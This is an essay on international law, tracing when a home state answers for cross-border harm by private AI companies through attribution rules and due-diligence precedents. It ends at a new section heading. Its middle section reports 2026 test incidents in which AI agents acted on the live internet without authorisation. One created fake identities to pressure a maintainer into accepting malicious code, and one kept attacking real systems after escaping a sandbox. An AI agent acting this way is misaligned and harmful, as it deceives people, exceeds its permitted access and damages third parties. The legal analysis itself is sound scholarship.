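# State due diligence duties for privately developed AI systems and the responsibility of the home state

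## How a state can answer for what a private AI company does

Private companies build most of the world's advanced AI systems, but international law mainly binds states and does not normally treat a company's actions as its government's. Suppose an AI system operated by an American company damages a hospital network in another country. That fact alone would not mean the United States had broken international law. But the United States may be responsible for its own failure if it did not take reasonable care to stop a company under its authority from harming other states. International lawyers call this care due diligence.

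In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal, the kind of incident that can lead to a dispute. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing, running code or using accounts.) In this case, Australia is the affected state, where the harm falls, and the United States is the home state, where the company is incorporated or headquartered.

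State responsibility is the set of rules on when a state has broken international law and what it owes as a result. The standard statement of these rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law. Its Articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. The International Court of Justice has described the central rule on state organs, now Article 4, as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

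### What makes an act wrongful

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state and breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as the state's own. This step is necessary because a state is a legal person and can act only through human beings.

Whether an act is attributable to a state and whether it breaches one of the state's obligations are separate questions. A customs officer's lawful search is an act of the state but breaches no obligation, while a private gang's raid across a border may do terrible damage without being an act of the state.

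In the Articles, the International Law Commission set out only secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken an obligation and what follows from the breach, such as a duty to stop and to make reparation. The obligations themselves, such as the duty to protect foreign embassies, come from primary rules. In a dispute over AI, an affected state therefore cannot win by citing the Articles alone. It also has to name a primary rule that bound the other government and that the other government broke. How much care a state owes depends on the primary rule. The Commission declined to set a general standard of fault, negligence or due diligence because such standards vary with the purpose of the rule.

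A state cannot defend itself by showing that it intended no harm, unless the primary rule makes intention an element of the breach. Nor can it rely on its own domestic law. Under Article 3, conduct that is lawful at home, or even compulsory there, can still be wrongful internationally. So if a state owed a duty to control AI companies, it cannot excuse its failure by pointing out that its own law gave it no power over them. The absence of damage may be a defence, depending on whether the primary rule requires harm for a breach.

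### When the company's act counts as the state's own

International law does not attribute to a state everything that its nationals and companies do. The International Law Commission rejects such a rule, partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A company's conduct is therefore not attributed to the United States just because the company is incorporated in Delaware. The rules of attribution are exhaustive, so a state answers for other people's acts outside those rules only if it has specifically agreed to, as the parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty did for private space activities.

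Article 4 covers the organs of the state, including ministries, legislatures, courts, police forces and any other body that forms part of the state, from the central government down to a town council. A federal state answers for its component units even if its constitution gives the central government no power over them, so a Californian regulator's decision is an act of the United States. A government cannot escape the rule by refusing to call a body an "organ" when it in fact works as one.

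A private AI developer is not an organ of the state, but Article 4 does cover the government's side of its dealings with the developer. If a ministry licenses a company to train or sell a model, granting the licence is an act of the state, and so is any carelessness in granting it. The international lawyer Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that developing or purchasing an AI system can also be an act of the state. A government may therefore be in breach before anyone has used the system, for example if it acquires military software without checking that the software can comply with the laws of war. None of this makes the licensee's or seller's own later conduct attributable to the state.

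Under Article 5, a state also answers for bodies outside its formal structure, including private companies, that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of security firms that guard prisons and hold powers of detention and discipline. The state answers only for what the company does in exercising that authority. If a railway company has police powers, the state answers for its policing but not its ticket sales.

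A licence to develop AI does not give a company governmental authority, because it only permits an activity under general regulation. Article 5 applies when the law hands over a public function. It would cover an AI company that a statute empowered to decide visa applications, for example, but only for those decisions. The decisions would be attributable to the state even if officials did not control them and, under Article 7, even if the company exceeded its authority or ignored its instructions. If the company's system refused applicants on grounds the statute forbade, those refusals would still be attributable to the state.

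Article 8 is the rule governments and AI companies are most likely to argue about. It attributes private conduct to a state when the private person or group was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that caused the complaint.

The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua argued that everything the contras did was therefore American conduct. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels but not for their violations of humanitarian law, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations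 took place. Heavy subsidies and the rebels' dependence on them were not enough to prove such control.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later adopted a looser test. In *Tadić* (1999), its Appeals Chamber required "overall control" of an armed force, which meant more than providing money and equipment and included helping to plan and supervise its military operations. The International Law Commission played down the disagreement, observing that *Tadić* concerned an individual's criminal liability and the classification of an armed conflict, and did not decide whether a state was responsible. In 2007, the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test under Article 8 in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

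Put an AI developer in the place of the contras and the bar looks high. A government may be the developer's largest customer, subsidise its data centres and promote its products abroad, and all of that together would still be support of the kind that failed in *Nicaragua*. Even ownership is insufficient. In one claim before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a state-owned oil company had seized property, and the seizure was not attributable to Iran because nothing proved that the state had used its ownership to direct it. (Where a government does use its shareholding to bring about a particular result, the answer changes.)

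A state is responsible for a particular operation that it directs. If an intelligence service tells a company to send its agents into a foreign ministry's network, the intrusion is the state's act, whatever the contract calls it. It is harder to assign responsibility when the instruction was lawful but the company's agent did something unlawful. Suppose a government hires a company to look for weaknesses in the government's own systems, and the agent strays into a network abroad. The Commission would ask whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. It starts from the position that a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if the outsiders were under the state's effective control at the time, their conduct is still attributed to the state even if they disregarded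 a particular instruction. Since AI agents quite often stray from what their operators intended, the state's responsibility could depend heavily on how closely officials had supervised the run.

Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The main example is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants who took the building were not at first acting for Iran. Once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, the continuing detention of the hostages became an act of the Iranian state.

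A state does not usually adopt a company's conduct merely by approving of it, because governments often express approval without meaning to accept responsibility. A minister who praised a national AI company after its agent had broken into a rival state's servers would probably not have adopted the break-in. A government that took over the agent's access and kept using it would be much closer to doing so. A state can even adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and regrets, provided it makes clear that it accepts responsibility, so a home state that apologises for a company's accident has some reason to word the apology carefully.

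### Why the AI agent is not itself responsible

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it owes no duties under international law. To determine who answers for its behaviour, lawyers therefore have to look for the people and bodies behind it.

Writers disagree a little about how easy attribution is. Some who write on autonomous weapons think it is straightforward, because everything a soldier does in an official capacity is the state's act, with or without AI. Boutin objects that this skips the question of whether there was any human conduct to attribute. The rules of attribution presuppose such conduct, but when a system acts faster than its operator can follow, the operator may have done nothing that contributed to the harm. A legal claim is also doubtful if it rests on an officer's formal approval of recommendations that the officer had no real chance to assess.

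Boutin's solution is to focus on the earlier decision to adopt the system and set the limits within which it could act, which is human conduct with a causal link to the result. On this account, as AI becomes more autonomous, the relevant conduct shifts from operators to the people who choose and deploy the systems, and there is no gap in state responsibility. Boutin also considers treating a highly autonomous AI as an agent of the state in its own right, under Article 8. This would solve the attribution problem, but it would imply that machines are independent actors, perhaps with moral agency or legal personality, which Boutin regards as highly debatable.

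The argument seems right within its scope, and most of it carries over to civilian AI. But it depends on who decided to deploy the system. Decision-makers in an army are organs of the state, while those in a private company are executives and engineers, so tracing an agent's conduct back to them leads to the company but not to the state.

### When the state answers for its own omission

A state can be responsible in connection with private conduct even if that conduct never becomes its own. It can be responsible for an omission just as it can for an action, and the International Law Commission notes that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as those based on actions. In the Tehran case, Iran was already responsible for an omission before it adopted the militants' conduct as its own, because its authorities had a duty to protect the embassy and took no appropriate steps to prevent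 the seizure or end it.

The idea is older than the Articles. In 1923, assassins killed several members of an international commission, including its chairman, on Greek territory while the commission was marking out the border with Albania. Jurists who advised the League of Nations on the incident concluded that a state is responsible for such a political crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and pursue the criminals. Greece could therefore be responsible for its own neglect, but the killings remained private acts.

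Attribution is rarely difficult in such a claim. Regulators, ministers, police forces and legislatures are all organs of the state, so their failures to act count as the state's own. The dispute is therefore about the other half of Article 2, namely whether the state owed a duty to act and whether it did enough.

Whether a state has done enough depends on the kind of obligation it has. An obligation of result requires the state to bring about a stated outcome. If a treaty obliges its parties to enact a uniform law, a party that has not enacted it is in breach, however hard its government tried, and no other party needs to show that it suffered any loss. An obligation of conduct requires effort, and a state can satisfy it even if the harm still happens. Due diligence obligations are obligations of conduct, so a serious accident at an AI company does not prove that its home state was careless.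 The affected state has to show what the home state should reasonably have done but did not.

The International Court of Justice applied the distinction in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim against Serbia. It found that the genocide at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia, since Serbia had not directed or effectively controlled the operation, but that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide. That duty required Serbia to use the means reasonably available to it, not to guarantee success, and Serbia had not used them despite its considerable influence over the perpetrators. An affected state with a complaint about a private AI company would usually hope to make a similar argument based on the home state's omissions, though it could not rely on the same duty, which comes from the Genocide Convention.

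Corporate due diligence is different from a state's duty of due diligence. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for AI, firms should identify and address harm connected with their own business. A state does not breach international law merely because one of its firms falls short of this standard, and it must still meet its own duty if its firms have good procedures.

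### A government's test and a company's test

Events in the summer of 2026 illustrate the contrast between the two kinds of claim. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network commonly used to disguise the origin of internet traffic. AISI had been setting agents a cyber security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

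In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its investigation identified no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. AISI was reporting on its own mistake, and when it published, it was still settling the scope of an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

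AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It is therefore very probably an organ of the state under Article 4, which would make its staff's decisions acts of the United Kingdom. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, and AISI had not built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI wrote that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

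The United Kingdom could reply that no official wanted the agents to deceive anyone. Article 7 would defeat this reply if an official had exceeded instructions, but an agent is not an official. The better answer is the one Boutin developed for military systems, which looks to the relevant human conduct. Here, that was the choice AISI's staff made, in the ordinary course of their work, to release capable agents onto the open internet without filters.

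Attribution alone would not establish a wrongful act, because an affected state would also have to identify an obligation that the United Kingdom breached. The failed approach to a maintainer offers little basis for such a claim, since no one has found that it caused harm. The American origin of the models does not make the United States responsible either. AISI receives them under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. A company that lends its model to a foreign government's testers is not acting on behalf of the United States.

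The private tests went worse. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber security evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. This happened because internet access was misconfigured in the environment, which a private firm, Irregular, had provided. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real production systems and continued the attack. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests by Irregular. In a separate set of OpenAI tests, agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised accounts on other online services.

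The intrusions that succeeded were the ones with no government behind them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that American officials instructed these tests or controlled how the companies ran them, and nobody has adopted the results. An affected state therefore cannot use Articles 4, 5, 8 or 11 to attribute the intrusions to the United States. It could complain only about what American authorities themselves failed to do, such as require secure test environments or enforce a rule about them, and it would need a primary rule that obliged them to act. The most promising candidate is the harm-prevention rule, the customary duty of a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm to other states.

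## Whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers AI

International courts developed the harm-prevention rule in disputes over smelter fumes, sea mines and river water, and none has yet applied it to AI. An affected state that invokes the rule against an AI company's home state therefore has to argue from these older cases. In describing the duty, the courts sometimes spoke of *significant harm* to another state and sometimes of *acts contrary to the rights* of other states. Both descriptions fit a smelter that poisons orchards in a neighbouring state, but software that copies a foreign ministry's files may violate the foreign state's rights without causing that kind of harm.

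### From a shipyard to a smelter

*La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), a paper annexed to the International Law Commission's annual report, traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners. In one of these disputes, a private British shipyard had built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and the Confederacy used the ship to raid Union merchant vessels. In 1872, arbitrators ordered Britain to compensate the United States because Britain had not used due diligence to stop the ship from leaving. The two governments had written that standard into a treaty the year before, so the arbitrators did not have to find it in customary law.

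Lawyers usually start the modern history of this duty with *Trail Smelter*, which also concerned a private company. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company ran a large zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two governments referred the remaining questions to a three-member tribunal.

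In 1938, the tribunal found that the fumes had done further damage between 1932 and 1937 and ordered an indemnity of $78,000, according to InforMEA, the United Nations' portal for environmental treaties. In its final award, published in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), it found no new damage since October 1937. The tribunal knew of no air pollution case decided by an international court, so it drew on United States Supreme Court decisions in similar disputes between American states, such as Georgia's suit over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. It concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is of serious consequence and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It then imposed lasting controls on the smelter, including automatic recorders to track the gas.

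The Trail Smelter award is a weaker precedent for AI than its fame suggests. The tribunal held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" without asking whether that conduct was attributable to Canada or whether any Canadian official had been careless. Canada had already assumed responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention, and the United States has no such convention with the countries that American AI companies might harm.

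But the tribunal also said that Canada had a duty, apart from its promises in the convention, to see that the smelter operated as international law required. It quoted the jurist Clyde Eagleton's view that a state must always protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction, and it noted that Canada had never questioned the principle.

The tribunal thought it harder to decide what counts as an injurious act, and gave a Swiss example. The canton of Soleure had sued the neighbouring canton of Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory. The federal court first stopped the shooting, then let it resume after Argovia had planned safety improvements, because Soleure's demand for the removal of all danger went too far. An affected state that complained about an AI company likewise could not demand that the home state eliminate every risk, and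 it would have to explain why the harm was of a kind that the law takes seriously.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the island of Corfu. More than forty sailors died. The United Kingdom could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible. Because Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, the Court inferred that nobody could have mined it without Albania's knowledge. Albania should therefore have warned the approaching ships, but it did not.

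The Court relied on the principle that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The wording does not limit this principle to mines, pollution or even physical damage, which is why lawyers who write about cyber operations and AI often cite it.

The formula does require knowledge. The Court refused to presume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory, but it allowed the victim state to rely on inference, since the other state usually holds the proof. Ridings points out that the word "knowingly" appears in the English text of the judgment but has no equivalent in the French. That word could matter a good deal in a dispute about AI. If the duty covers only what a government actually knows, a government that never asks its AI companies about dangerous incidents is less likely to be held responsible than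 one that requires reports. Coco and Dias (2024), in *Handle with Care*, avoid this result by reading the principle to cover acts that a state knows or *should* know are coming from its territory. That seems the better reading, because the narrower one would reward governments for staying uninformed.

### Pulp mills on a border river

The next important judgment also concerned private industry. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its side of the River Uruguay, which forms part of its border with Argentina, and a Finnish company had built one of them. Argentina argued that Uruguay had ignored the procedures in their treaty on the river and that the mill would pollute the water.

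In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by approving the mills without first giving the joint river commission the information that the treaty required. But the Court found that Argentina had not proved that the mill had harmed the river or that Uruguay had supervised it carelessly. The Court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open.

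The judgment is relevant here mainly for its statement of the customary rule that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to another state's environment. Besides having good laws, the state must enforce them with some vigilance and keep control over public and private operators. A home state with an excellent AI statute could therefore still fail in its duty if no one checked whether companies obeyed it.

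The Court also said that this rule of prevention has its origins in the due diligence that a state owes within its territory. Ridings takes that wording to mean that due diligence is not limited to the environment. The inference is fair but of limited use to an affected state, because it shows that the environmental duty grew from a broader idea of due diligence without establishing how much of that broader idea is binding law.

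### The climate opinion

The International Court of Justice addressed the rule again on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change that the UN General Assembly had requested. The opinion does not bind states in the way a judgment binds the parties to a case, but it is the Court's most authoritative recent account of the duty.

The Court held that the duty applied to the climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct cross-border harm, such as fumes from an identifiable smelter, and not a global process with countless contributors. It also held that a risk of significant harm could arise from the combined acts of many states and private actors, even if nobody could readily identify one state's share. The Court had already said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that states must ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the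 environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control.

This helps with AI, because a model can do damage by a long route: one company trains it, another builds an agent on it, a customer abroad runs the agent, and a server in a fourth country is the one that fails. After the climate opinion, a home state can hardly argue that the duty does not apply merely because the route was indirect. (Whether the affected state can prove causation, which it must do to obtain reparation, is another matter.)

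The Court's reasoning on private companies is even more useful. Several participants argued that emissions from private firms are not attributable to states. The Court replied that the wrongful conduct is the state's own failure to regulate the firms with due diligence, so an affected state does not need to attribute the firms' emissions to a state. That failure might be a lack of legislation, but the Court also mentioned granting licences to explore for fossil fuels and providing subsidies. It endorsed an observation by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court for maritime disputes, that due diligence is particularly relevant where private persons carry out most of the activity. Private companies plainly carry out most frontier AI development.

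In setting out the standard for a state's regulation of private actors, the Court cited *Pulp Mills* and its judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, which was not an environmental case. It quoted its judgment on Serbia's duty to prevent genocide to explain the effort that due diligence requires. The Court thus treated due diligence as a single approach that applies across very different fields, which makes it hard to argue that the approach does not apply when the private actor is a software company.

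A method does not by itself create an obligation, and the Court consistently described the duity as one to prevent significant harm to the *environment*. The best argument for a wider duty is the Court's own account of the duty's origins. It listed *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* as the first sources, and said it had derived the environmental duty from the no-harm principle in *Corfu Channel*. If the environmental duty is one branch of a general principle, there may be others. The Court did not say so, but it had no reason to in a case about greenhouse gases.

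The Court also held that any state may invoke another's breach, even if it has suffered no injury, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. An uninjured state can ask for the breach to stop but cannot claim reparation for itself. This right of uninjured states probably would not carry over to most AI incidents. A government portal belongs to one state, and although other governments may worry about what happened to it, they could not easily claim the same kind of common interest.

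### Significant harm and the rights of states

An affected state can thus draw on two related duties. The harm-prevention rule, in the form that courts have clearly accepted, requires a state to take care over activities that risk significant damage to another state's environment. This duty begins as soon as the risk exists, even if the activity is lawful and no one has yet suffered harm. The *Corfu Channel* principle can apply to any subject matter, but the affected state must identify a right of its own and show that the other state knew, or should have known, what was happening.

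Suppose an AI agent interferes with the controls of a chemical plant on a border river and the plant releases poison downstream. The case looks like *Pulp Mills*, except that software caused the release. That difference should not matter, since the affected state has suffered environmental damage either way.

Suppose that the agent copies tax records from a foreign government's server and damages nothing. No court has treated the loss of confidential data as environmental harm, and calling it that would be a strange use of the term. The affected state would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel* and argue that the intrusion infringed its sovereignty.

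One difficulty for that argument is that the intruder is private. A company does not owe another state the duties that states owe one another, so it is unclear how its acts can be contrary to that state's rights. Coco and Dias answer that the acts need not be internationally wrongful or attributable to any state, and that private actors can commit them. They cite *Corfu Channel* and a 1920s arbitration about British property in Spanish Morocco. The arbitrator in *Island of Palmas* (1928) similarly said that sovereignty over territory brings with it a duty to protect the rights of other states within that territory, particularly their right to integrity and inviolability. On this view, the law protects the affected state's rights regardless of who interferes with them.

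Governments disagree about whether one state's unauthorised entry into another's computer systems in itself violates sovereignty. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that entry into French systems may do so. The British government has said since 2018 that it sees no specific rule against such entry, and that a cyber operation below the use of force is unlawful mainly when it amounts to coercive intervention in another state's affairs. An AI agent that enters a server without authorisation while trying to finish a task does not coerce anyone, so on the British view the *Corfu Channel* principle would offer little protection against it.

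Purely private losses are even harder to bring under the duty. If an AI agent drained a foreign company's accounts, the company's home government could argue that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal's rule covers injury to "properties or persons". But the tribunal was referring to injury by fumes, and no court has extended its rule to financial loss through a computer network.

### The limit to physical consequences

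The International Law Commission has tried once to write down the harm-prevention rule, in its 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles are an obvious text to cite in a dispute about dangerous technology, but Article 1 limits them to activities that risk significant transboundary harm through their *physical consequences*.

The Commission set this limit for practical reasons. Ridings recounts that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first member the Commission put in charge of the subject, originally meant to study all activities within a state's territory or jurisdiction that cause harm abroad. According to its commentary, the Commission narrowed the work to the physical environment to keep the topic manageable, since the articles might otherwise have covered harm from states' monetary and economic policies. A rise in one country's interest rates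 can do significant harm in another, and few governments would agree to a duty to prevent that.

According to the commentary, the harm must also follow from the physical quality of the activity. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the stockpile might explode, because explosiveness is a property of what is stored, but not the risk that somebody might use the weapons in a war.

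This example makes the articles hard to apply to AI. A data centre has physical effects, so if it polluted a neighbouring state's river, the articles would apply as they would to a factory. But the dangers that worry governments come mostly from what a model does or what someone does with it. The articles do not cover data theft, fraud, disinformation or the corruption of software. If a criminal used a model's advice to make a pathogen, the harm would be physical, but the way it came about would resemble the use of stockpiled weapons more than their accidental explosion.

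An AI agent that shuts down a hospital's power supply is harder to classify. People may die, which is a physical harm, but the activity that the home state was supposed to supervise was training and running a computer program, and the deaths result from the program's instructions. If electricity moving through machines counted as a physical process for this purpose, nearly every activity would qualify and the limit would exclude almost nothing. A court that gave weight to the commentary would therefore probably hesitate to find that the duty applies.

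The Commission limited what it codified, but it did not decide that states are free to ignore other kinds of harm. Ridings describes the 2001 articles as limited in their application and gives this as a reason for new work. Because of the limit, an affected state can rely on the most detailed written version of the duty only by analogy in most disputes about software.

### The dispute over a general duty

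International lawyers disagree about whether states have a general duty to prevent harm to other states. If courts recognised one, an affected state would only have to show that the harm was serious and that the home state had been careless.

Coco and Dias think the argument has become stuck on how to classify due diligence, which, they note, scholars have variously called a general principle of law, a self-standing obligation and a standard of behaviour. They propose asking instead what states must do to prevent, stop and redress particular harms. They find a "patchwork" of obligations in different fields, many of which use due diligence as a flexible standard. These include the duties to prevent genocide and marine pollution, as well as obligations under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Coco and Dias first developed this account for cyber operations and then applied it to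 AI.

Neil McDonald's *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019) is more restrictive. It concludes that international law contains no free-standing duty of due diligence, and that a state owes due diligence only when a particular primary rule requires it.

These positions overlap. Coco and Dias also treat due diligence as a standard that belongs to other obligations, and nobody in the debate thinks that a state must prevent every harm abroad. They disagree about how general some of those obligations are. Coco and Dias identify two of general application, the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm principle, and say that both require due diligence in the development and deployment of AI. If they are right, existing obligations leave no large gap for AI. Otherwise, an affected state must rely on more specialised rules, which may not cover its injury.

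Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Coco and Dias treat international obligations as technology-neutral, so a rule that binds states in general also applies to new technology without proof of a separate custom. Sceptical governments reply that a customary rule needs both state practice and states' belief that the law requires that practice, and that they find too little of either for computers.

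The argument from neutrality works well for the rule in *Corfu Channel*, which the Court stated in terms of territory and rights, without reference to any technology. It works less well for the harm-prevention rule, which the courts have accepted for damage to the environment. A claimant who applies that rule to stolen data changes the protected interest as well as the technology, and the change of interest needs separate support.

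### What governments have said about cyber operations

The nearest state practice comes from two decades of diplomacy over cyber operations, which raise a similar problem. A private group in one country attacks computers in another, and the victim asks why the first country's government did not stop it.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, supports a binding duty. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts combined the two older tests, so an affected state has to show both an effect on its rights and serious consequences, though the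 consequences need not be physical.

The Manual's duty is narrower than the environmental one because the experts rejected a general obligation to take preventive measures or monitor networks. Rule 7 would require American officials to act if they learned that an agent was inside a foreign hospital's network, but it would not require them to have licensed the developer, inspected its test environments or demanded safety evaluations in advance. Yet most proposals for regulating frontier AI focus on those precautions, since an agent may finish its work before any official hears of it.

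Experts wrote the Manual, and governments have been more cautious. In 2015, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on voluntary norms for the use of information technology. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of that technology. The wording resembles *Corfu Channel*, but it is a recommendation, and it refers to internationally wrongful acts, which on a literal reading excludes the unaided conduct of a private company. A later group explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps once it knows of such activity, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks.

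The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have since declined to recognise a binding duty. The United States took the broadest position, saying in its 2021 contribution to the United Nations group that it had not identified the practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law. The United Kingdom argued more narrowly that year that, because states had put the idea into a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough practice for a specific customary rule about cyberspace. Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, said in December 2020 that states' cooperation against harmful cyber activity had been voluntary and did not amount to a binding rule.

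France, Germany and the Netherlands take the opposite view. In a July 2019 letter to parliament, the Dutch foreign minister treated due diligence as an obligation whose breach can be an internationally wrongful act, but acknowledged that not every country agrees. Germany said in 2021 that the due diligence principle applies to cyberspace. Coco and Dias observe that France, the Netherlands and Finland have each called due diligence both a principle and an obligation, and think this has added to the confusion about its nature.

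The British argument from the voluntary norm is weaker than it looks, because states often repeat existing legal duties in political documents, and doing so does not release them from those duties. Still, several governments insisted on the word "should", which they would have had little reason to do if they believed they were bound. States are divided, and a court could not easily find a settled custom specific to computers in the record.

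The disagreement over the general duty matters for AI because the United States, the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, has denied that duty most broadly. A state that objects to a new customary rule while it is forming, and keeps objecting, can avoid being bound by it. An affected state would therefore want to argue that no new rule is forming, because the *Corfu Channel* principle has bound every state since at least 1949 and AI is merely another use of territory. It could add that the United States, as claimant, won the *Alabama* arbitration, *Trail Smelter* and the Tehran case by insisting on other governments' duties regarding private people. This record would be awkward for the United States but not decisive, since its lawyers could answer that the duty came from treaties in *Alabama*, from Canada's acceptance of responsibility in *Trail Smelter*, and from the law on embassies in the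 Tehran case.

### Who has applied the duty to AI

Coco and Dias make the firmest claim, that international law requires states to exercise care in the design, development and deployment of AI, and that states may be liable for failing to prevent, halt or redress harm, whoever causes it. As an example of acts contrary to other states' rights, they describe foreign actors who exploit social media platforms' recommendation algorithms to spread falsehoods about elections and Covid-19 treatments.

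The chapter was written in July 2021, before companies were selling agents that act by themselves, and its example is dated because it involves people who misuse a system for their own ends. It is also a hard case, because disinformation violates the rule against intervention only if it is coercive, and governments rarely agree about when persuasion becomes coercion. An agent that breaks into a government server is in some ways a better example, since the act is easier to identify and the server clearly belongs to the affected state.

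Four years later, Dias dealt with AI agents directly in work for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. The resulting article, *Governing AI Agents Globally* (Just Security, 2025), is more guarded, stating that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. The duty it describes covers harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

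Dias also identified two obstacles. The first is that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. The second is that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and an agent may do something nobody predicted. The climate opinion largely removes the first obstacle. The second is more serious, but it depends on how precisely a government has to foresee the harm, and the law has never required a state to know in advance who the victim will be. Nobody could have predicted which organisations Claude would break into during the tests that Anthropic later reviewed. But after Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's own testers had all disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet, any competent regulator could foresee that it would happen again somewhere.

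In September 2026, Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh's interest is notable because he was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama and knows how the American government defends its positions on international law. But a call for new legal efforts does not establish that the duty to prevent cross-border harm already covers AI.

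These are the views of scholars and advocates, and courts use such writing to identify customary law, not to create it. On these views, an affected state has a good claim when AI damages the environment across a border, because the harm-prevention rule covers the damage whatever caused it. The claim is reasonable but open to dispute when an intrusion leaves only digital traces. The home state can deny that the intrusion infringed any right, and it can also deny that it had a general duty to prevent the intrusion.

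### The International Law Commission's new topic

The International Law Commission may eventually reduce the uncertainty. In the 2024 paper, Ridings proposed that the Commission study due diligence across international law, and listed AI development, space law and global health among the new fields where the concept is relevant. Ridings thinks due diligence can be regarded as a general principle of law that produces specific duties in different fields. That would help an affected state, because a general principle could support a duty over AI before governments had built up much practice on AI specifically.

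The same paper also supports the sceptics. Ridings concedes that the legal nature, scope and content of the duty are not well defined, and gives this as a reason to study it. The home state's lawyers could cite that concession.

The paper proposes a subject and outlines the questions to study, but it contains no draft rules that a court could apply. The Commission also works more slowly than the AI industry. It put state responsibility on its provisional list of subjects in 1949 and completed the articles in 2001. It had already spent years on the topic that produced the prevention articles when it split the work in two in 1997 so that it could finish the part on prevention.

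## The human rights and precautionary arguments for a duty to regulate

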